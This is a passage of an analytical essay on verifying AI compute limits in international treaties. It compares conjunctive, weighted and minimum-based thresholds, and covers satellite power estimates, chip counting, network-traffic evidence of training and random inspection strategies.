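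The new limit also affects work unrelated to AI. NVIDIA recommends the H200 for simulations and other scientific computing that needs fast access to a lot of data. Sixteen H200s in a chemistry department would have been exempt under the original text, but would have to be declared under the revised one, whatever they were used for. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology, but these exceptions raise the limits on training and do not remove the duty to declare hardware.

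The memory limit burdens owners of old chips the most relative to what their hardware can do. Patel and Singh price an A100 at $10,000–15,000 and an H100 at $25,000–30,000. Seventeen A100s cost $170,000–255,000 and have a third of the permitted speed, but their 1,360 GB of memory is over the limit. Sixteen H100s cost $400,000–480,000 and remain exempt. A poorer laboratory might therefore have to accept inspections that a richer one with much faster hardware avoids.

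Declaring a cluster would burden its owner, who might have to move the chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, and would need approval for any later transfer, with 14 days' notice. But the laboratory would keep its hardware and could continue its permitted work, so some over-inclusion seems acceptable. The same 1,280 GB threshold would be much harder to defend as a limit on what a laboratory may own.

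The memory limit would also burden inspectors. It lowers the threshold to ten H200s or six MI325Xs, which adds many small and mostly harmless sites to their search. The drafters already expected clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and called their compute limit of 16 H100s challenging.

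## What inspectors can conclude from one dimension

Inspectors who find a site may be able to measure only one of its dimensions well. The rule for combining the limits determines what they can conclude from that measurement. Let r₁ be the measured ratio, and suppose the inspectors know nothing about the other ratios except that none is negative.

Under a conjunctive threshold, a reading above 1 proves a violation, because one breach is enough, but a reading of 1 or less is inconclusive, because another ratio could be above 1. Under a minimum-based formula, a reading of 1 or less proves compliance, because the lowest ratio cannot be higher than the one measured. A reading above 1 is inconclusive, because the site may still be within its limit on another dimension.

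Under a weighted index, a reading proves a violation only if its own term, w₁r₁, exceeds the cap of 1. No reading proves compliance by itself, because the other terms could be large. Inspectors also need an upper bound uᵢ on each of the other ratios, and the bounds must satisfy

w₁r₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ ≤ 1

| Rule | Reading that proves a violation | Reading that proves compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive threshold | r₁ above 1 | none |
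| Weighted index | r₁ above 1 / w₁ | none without bounds on the other ratios |
| Minimum-based formula | none | r₁ of 1 or less |

The fleet from the first section has ratios of 1.3 for arithmetic speed, 0.8 for memory capacity and 0.6 for interconnect bandwidth. An inspector who measures only arithmetic speed can prove that the fleet violates a conjunctive threshold, but can't determine whether it complies with the weighted index or the minimum-based formula. With equal weights, the arithmetic ratio would have to exceed 3 to put the index over its limit regardless of the other two ratios. Measuring only the interconnect bandwidth is enough to prove that the fleet complies with the minimum-based formula, but not to determine whether it complies with the other two rules.

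The rules therefore place the burden of proof on different sides. Under a conjunctive threshold, an accuser needs only one reliable measurement of a breach, while the accused can clear itself only by opening every dimension to inspection. Under a minimum-based formula, the accuser has to prove a breach on every dimension, and the accused can clear itself by showing only its lowest ratio. A weighted index makes proof difficult for both sides.

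The weights in an index also determine which measurements are useful. If power has a weight of 0.1, inspectors can prove a violation from power alone only when a site uses more than ten times the power limit. Drafters who want an enforceable index would put a large weight on whatever inspectors measure best, which may not be what the treaty is meant to restrain.

### What inspectors can see

Power is the only dimension that inspectors can estimate without entering a site. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's analysts identify the cooling units in satellite images, estimate the capacity of each from its type, size and number of fans, and calculate

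IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the value in a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are symmetric, inspectors can be about 90% confident of a breach when a site's estimated power is 1.4 times the limit. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The analysts once estimated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

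The method also needs a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. At 1 MW, a data centre's cooling units look like those on hospitals and hotels. Electricity records could help, but utilities would have to cooperate, and a steady load of 10 MW could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine.

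Inspectors need access to the building to count chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that governments could immediately begin inspections to count the chips and install cameras. Once inspectors know the chip models, they can look up each chip's memory capacity and bandwidth in data sheets. This is less reliable for graphics cards, because workshops can add memory to them.

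Inspectors can trace a site's cables and read the rated speed of its network equipment, but someone can move a cable the next day. Counters record the actual traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic over NVLink and PCIe, although NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

Data sheets also list arithmetic speed, the last dimension, but confirming it requires a test on the chip, as in the US laboratory checks on exports. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing chips with known reference chips or, for more precision, removing a chip's layers and scanning its features. Counting the operations a chip actually performs is harder still, because chips use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed. Ansari says secure on-chip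 operation counters need further research, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely.

| Dimension | Best evidence | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | cooling equipment, electricity meters | none above about 10 MW | does not identify the chips |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | chip count and data sheets | entry to the site | owners can expand some cards |
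| Interconnect bandwidth | cabling, traffic counters | entry, and software on the servers | changes quickly |
| Arithmetic speed | tests on the chips | use of the hardware | depends on software and number format |

This order is awkward for treaty drafters. Most proposals limit arithmetic speed, which is the dimension inspectors need the most access to confirm. Power is the easiest to observe, but it matters only because of the computing it supports.

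### From power to arithmetic speed

A reliable measurement of one dimension can put an upper bound on another. If no known chip performs more than e operations per second for each watt it draws, then a site with P watts cannot perform more than

F ≤ P × e

operations per second. Cooling, networking and other equipment also use power, so a real site falls well short of the bound.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt and Meta's MTIA, the most efficient chip at the time, at 2.1 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also gives an improvement of about 40% a year as of 2025. The table applies the bound to a 10 MW site. Its last two rows extend the trend from MTIA and do not describe particular chips.

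| Most efficient chip assumed | Trillion FLOP/s per watt | Upper bound at 10 MW (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.41 | 14,300 |
| MTIA (October 2024) | 2.1 | 21,200 |
| One year of 40% improvement | 2.9 | 29,700 |
| Two years of 40% improvement | 4.1 | 41,600 |

A 10 MW data centre would hold far fewer H100s than the upper bound of 14,300. Epoch AI finds that the main AI chips account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres, which is enough for about 5,700 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb gives 10,000. Inspectors can use 5,700 as a likely figure, but if they want proof they have to use 14,300, since an owner might have an unusually efficient building.

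Suppose a treaty limits a site to 20,000 H100-equivalents. If the H100 is the most efficient chip available, a reading of 10 MW proves that the site's arithmetic speed is within the limit. Once the more efficient MTIA is available, the same reading no longer proves this. After two more years of improvement in chip efficiency, inspectors could clear only sites drawing less than 4.8 MW, which are too small for satellites to find reliably.

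Inspectors can estimate a site's computing capacity from its power much better if they know whose chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips holds 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 on 237 MW for a site with Google's own chips. Both estimates are based on 8-bit operations. At those rates, 10 MW would support about 4,800 H100-equivalents of Huawei's hardware or 8,400 of Google's.

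The same method can bound memory. A site that used all of its 10 MW for H100s, H200s or MI325Xs could have at most the memory bandwidth of 20,500 H100s and the memory capacity of 32,000 H100s. If a treaty's limits on arithmetic speed, bandwidth and capacity are all above these bounds, a power reading is enough to show that the site complies under any of the three rules. The index needs only one bound because it is a sum. On the arithmetic-heavy index, the H200 has the highest score per watt of the three chips, so no mixture of them on 10 MW can score above about 15,500 units. A new chip could raise any of these bounds, so inspectors would have to keep the list of chips current.

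Inspectors could also use a fleet's memory to estimate an upper bound on its arithmetic speed, but the right ratio of speed to memory differs between manufacturers. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's chips to have 9 times as much arithmetic speed per GB of memory as Huawei's in 2028, up from nearly 3 times in 2026. If so, a bound based on NVIDIA's 2028 ratio would overstate the arithmetic speed of a Huawei fleet about ninefold.

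These bounds can support a finding of compliance but not one of violation, because a site that draws 100 MW may be full of old chips or may not run AI at all. Spare chips in a storeroom draw no power, so inspectors would still have to count chips to verify a cap on what a party owns.

### Network traffic as evidence of training

Inspectors who can monitor a site's network may be able to tell whether its servers are training a model together. During training, servers that hold copies of the same model must repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections to its parameters. During inference, a server receives a question and returns an answer, and has little need to contact the others.

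Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this difference on two servers with two A100s each, connected by an ordinary 100-gigabit network. A small program on each server recorded the traffic every 15 seconds. They continued training two language models, one of them Llama 3.1 8B, and then ran separate models to generate text, images and video.

Training produced average traffic of 2–3 GB/s between the servers. All three kinds of inference stayed below 1 MB/s. Text used around 10 KB/s, and image generation, the most demanding, peaked at about 700 KB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep such a training run from finishing in a reasonable time. One ordinary run of the 8-billion-parameter model moved more than 10 TB. Moving 10 TB takes under an hour and a half at 2 GB/s, but about 116 days at 1 MB/s.

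This is probably the best practical case for relying on one dimension. Under such a limit, interconnect is the input that constrains training across servers. An inspector who trusts the limit can therefore conclude, without measuring the servers' arithmetic speed or memory, that they are not efficiently training a large model together. The same reasoning underlies a minimum-based formula with training as its reference task. But the limit does not restrict inference or prevent training on chips within a single server, so the inspector cannot rule out either.

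The experiment was also very small, using four chips without NVLink and models that fitted on one or two of them. The 1 MB/s threshold would not suit a larger installation. The researchers estimate that a 72-chip unit serving DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, needs about 1.4 MB/s for inference. They estimate that training the same model needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic, so there is plenty of room for a higher threshold. Loading a model is a bigger practical problem. A 140 GB model would take 39 hours to load over a 1 MB/s connection, so a treaty would need an exception for loading.

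Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. It combines a lot of inference with a little conventional training, so its traffic may be harder to distinguish from inference traffic. This omission is a serious gap because developers have relied on reinforcement learning more and more. The tests also left out scientific work such as weather simulation.

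Traffic is also different from interconnect bandwidth. The two servers could exchange up to 12.5 GB/s in each direction during every test, including those in which they sent almost nothing. Under a treaty that limits bandwidth, their ratio would be the same whether they were training or idle. Inspectors who measure high traffic can conclude that the connection is at least that fast, but they can't infer its capacity from low traffic unless they also control the limit.

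### Operations estimated from three signals

A separate experiment tested whether an inspector could estimate the number of operations in a training run without seeing its code. The researcher connected two V100s, NVIDIA data-centre chips from 2017, by NVLink and recorded their power, the activity of their memory and the traffic between them. The basic estimate was

operations = (energy − memory energy − link energy − overhead) / energy per operation

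where "energy" means the amount above the idle level. The researcher ran 88 small training workloads ten times each. Two thirds of the workloads served to set the constants in the formula and the remaining third to test it, and the researcher repeated this with 200 random divisions. A software tool that counts operations from the sizes of the tables being multiplied supplied the true values.

| Method | Median error |
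|---|---|
| Power, memory and network signals | 15.1% |
| Power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

Adding the two extra signals to the simple formula made the estimate worse. This is encouraging for inspectors who have only a power meter, but the choice of workloads probably favoured power-only estimates. Every run kept the chips active at least 80% of the time and used 16-bit arithmetic, so the energy per operation should have varied less than it would across a real data centre. Baker and colleagues expect that inspectors may be able to infer only a "menu of options" from power, such as one number of operations if the chips were training and another if they were running inference. Memory and network signals could then help inspectors choose between them.

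The workloads also processed random tokens instead of real text, on chips with only 16 GB of memory, and the experiment used the same two chips for calibration and testing. Even under these conditions, half of the neural network's estimates were off by more than 10.4%. The power readings came from the chips' own sensors, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate an outside meter would be.

For a hardware cap, an estimate of the operations a site performed gives a lower bound on its capacity. A site that performs 10²⁴ operations in a day must average at least 1.16 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 11,700 H100-equivalents. Under a conjunctive threshold with a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents, that estimate would prove a violation even if it were 10% too high. A low count would not prove compliance, because the chips may have been idle. Measurements of use are therefore better than the power bound for proving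 violations, but worse for ruling them out.

These inferences become less reliable if an operator tries to mislead the inspectors. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone constrain computation only weakly in that case.

### What parties do when inspectors watch one dimension

If inspectors measure only one dimension, a party can expand on the others. Suppose a conjunctive threshold limits a fleet to the power, arithmetic speed and memory of 100 H100s, but inspectors measure only power. The limits include 70 kilowatts for the chips and 8,000 GB of memory. A party that replaces its H100s with H200s still draws 70 kilowatts and has the same arithmetic speed, but its memory rises to 14,100 GB. A fleet of 70 MI325Xs also draws 70 kilowatts and has 17,920 GB. Both fleets violate the treaty's memory limit, but their power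 readings are the same as before. In practice, the conjunctive threshold works as a limit on power alone, so substitution is possible again.

Under a minimum-based formula, the same purchases are legal, so inspectors have no violation to detect. One low ratio satisfies the cap regardless of the other ratios, which makes the formula easy to verify but also easy to game.

A weighted index falls between the two. More memory raises the score and may push it over the cap, but inspectors who measure only power cannot tell whether it has. A party would do best to buy mostly in dimensions that inspectors do not measure, even if those dimensions have high weights.

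Monitoring only power also favours whichever party has the more efficient chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Google site in Omaha has about 1.8 times as much arithmetic speed per megawatt as the Huawei site in Horinger. Epoch's projections for 2028 imply a ratio of 5.7, with 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in Omaha and 141,000 on 351 MW in Horinger. These are only two sites, and the projections may be wrong, but China would have good reason to reject a treaty that treated equal power readings as equal compliance.

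### Random checks of the other dimensions

Inspectors can reduce the incentive to shift by occasionally checking the dimensions they don't monitor continuously. Suppose they monitor power continuously and check one of the other four dimensions at random on each visit. If a site exceeds the limit on one of those four, each visit has a one-in-four chance of revealing it. The chance of having found it rises to 68% after four visits and 90% after eight. On average, inspectors need four visits to find the breach.

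Measuring all four dimensions on every visit finds a breach on the first visit. With quarterly visits, checking one randomly chosen dimension per visit delays discovery by nine months on average and still takes an average of four measurements to find the breach. Random checks save measurements only at sites that comply, where inspectors make one per visit instead of four. They make sense if most sites comply and a delay of some months is tolerable, but less sense if a party could use the extra hardware to finish a prohibited training run before the next visit.

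Measuring all five dimensions may take less than five times the work of measuring one. Once inspectors identify a chip's model, they can read its rated arithmetic speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth from its data sheet. They also don't need to examine every chip. If 5% of a large fleet differs from the declaration, a random sample of 59 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one that differs. If 1% differs, the same chance requires a sample of 299. Small discrepancies hardly matter for a cap, since replacing 5% of a fleet of H100s with H200s adds less than 4% to the fleet's total memory.

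More detailed measurements are expensive. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, while precise readings for individual chips could require altering the servers to add thousands of components, one per chip. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues regard every verification tool as imperfect and recommend combining tools that make up for one another's weaknesses. Inspectors here could reasonably combine continuous power readings, random samples of chips and a continuous limit on traffic between servers. Sampling suits the chips because a check of an H100's memory remains valid for years, but the traffic limit has to be continuous because a check of the cabling describes only the day of the visit.

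Random checks work much better with a conjunctive threshold than with the other two rules, because a single check that finds one dimension over its limit can prove a violation, even if inspectors never measure the others. Under an index, one result is rarely decisive, and inspectors can't simply add up results from different months because the site may have changed in between. Under a minimum-based formula, they would have to show that every dimension was above its limit at the same time.
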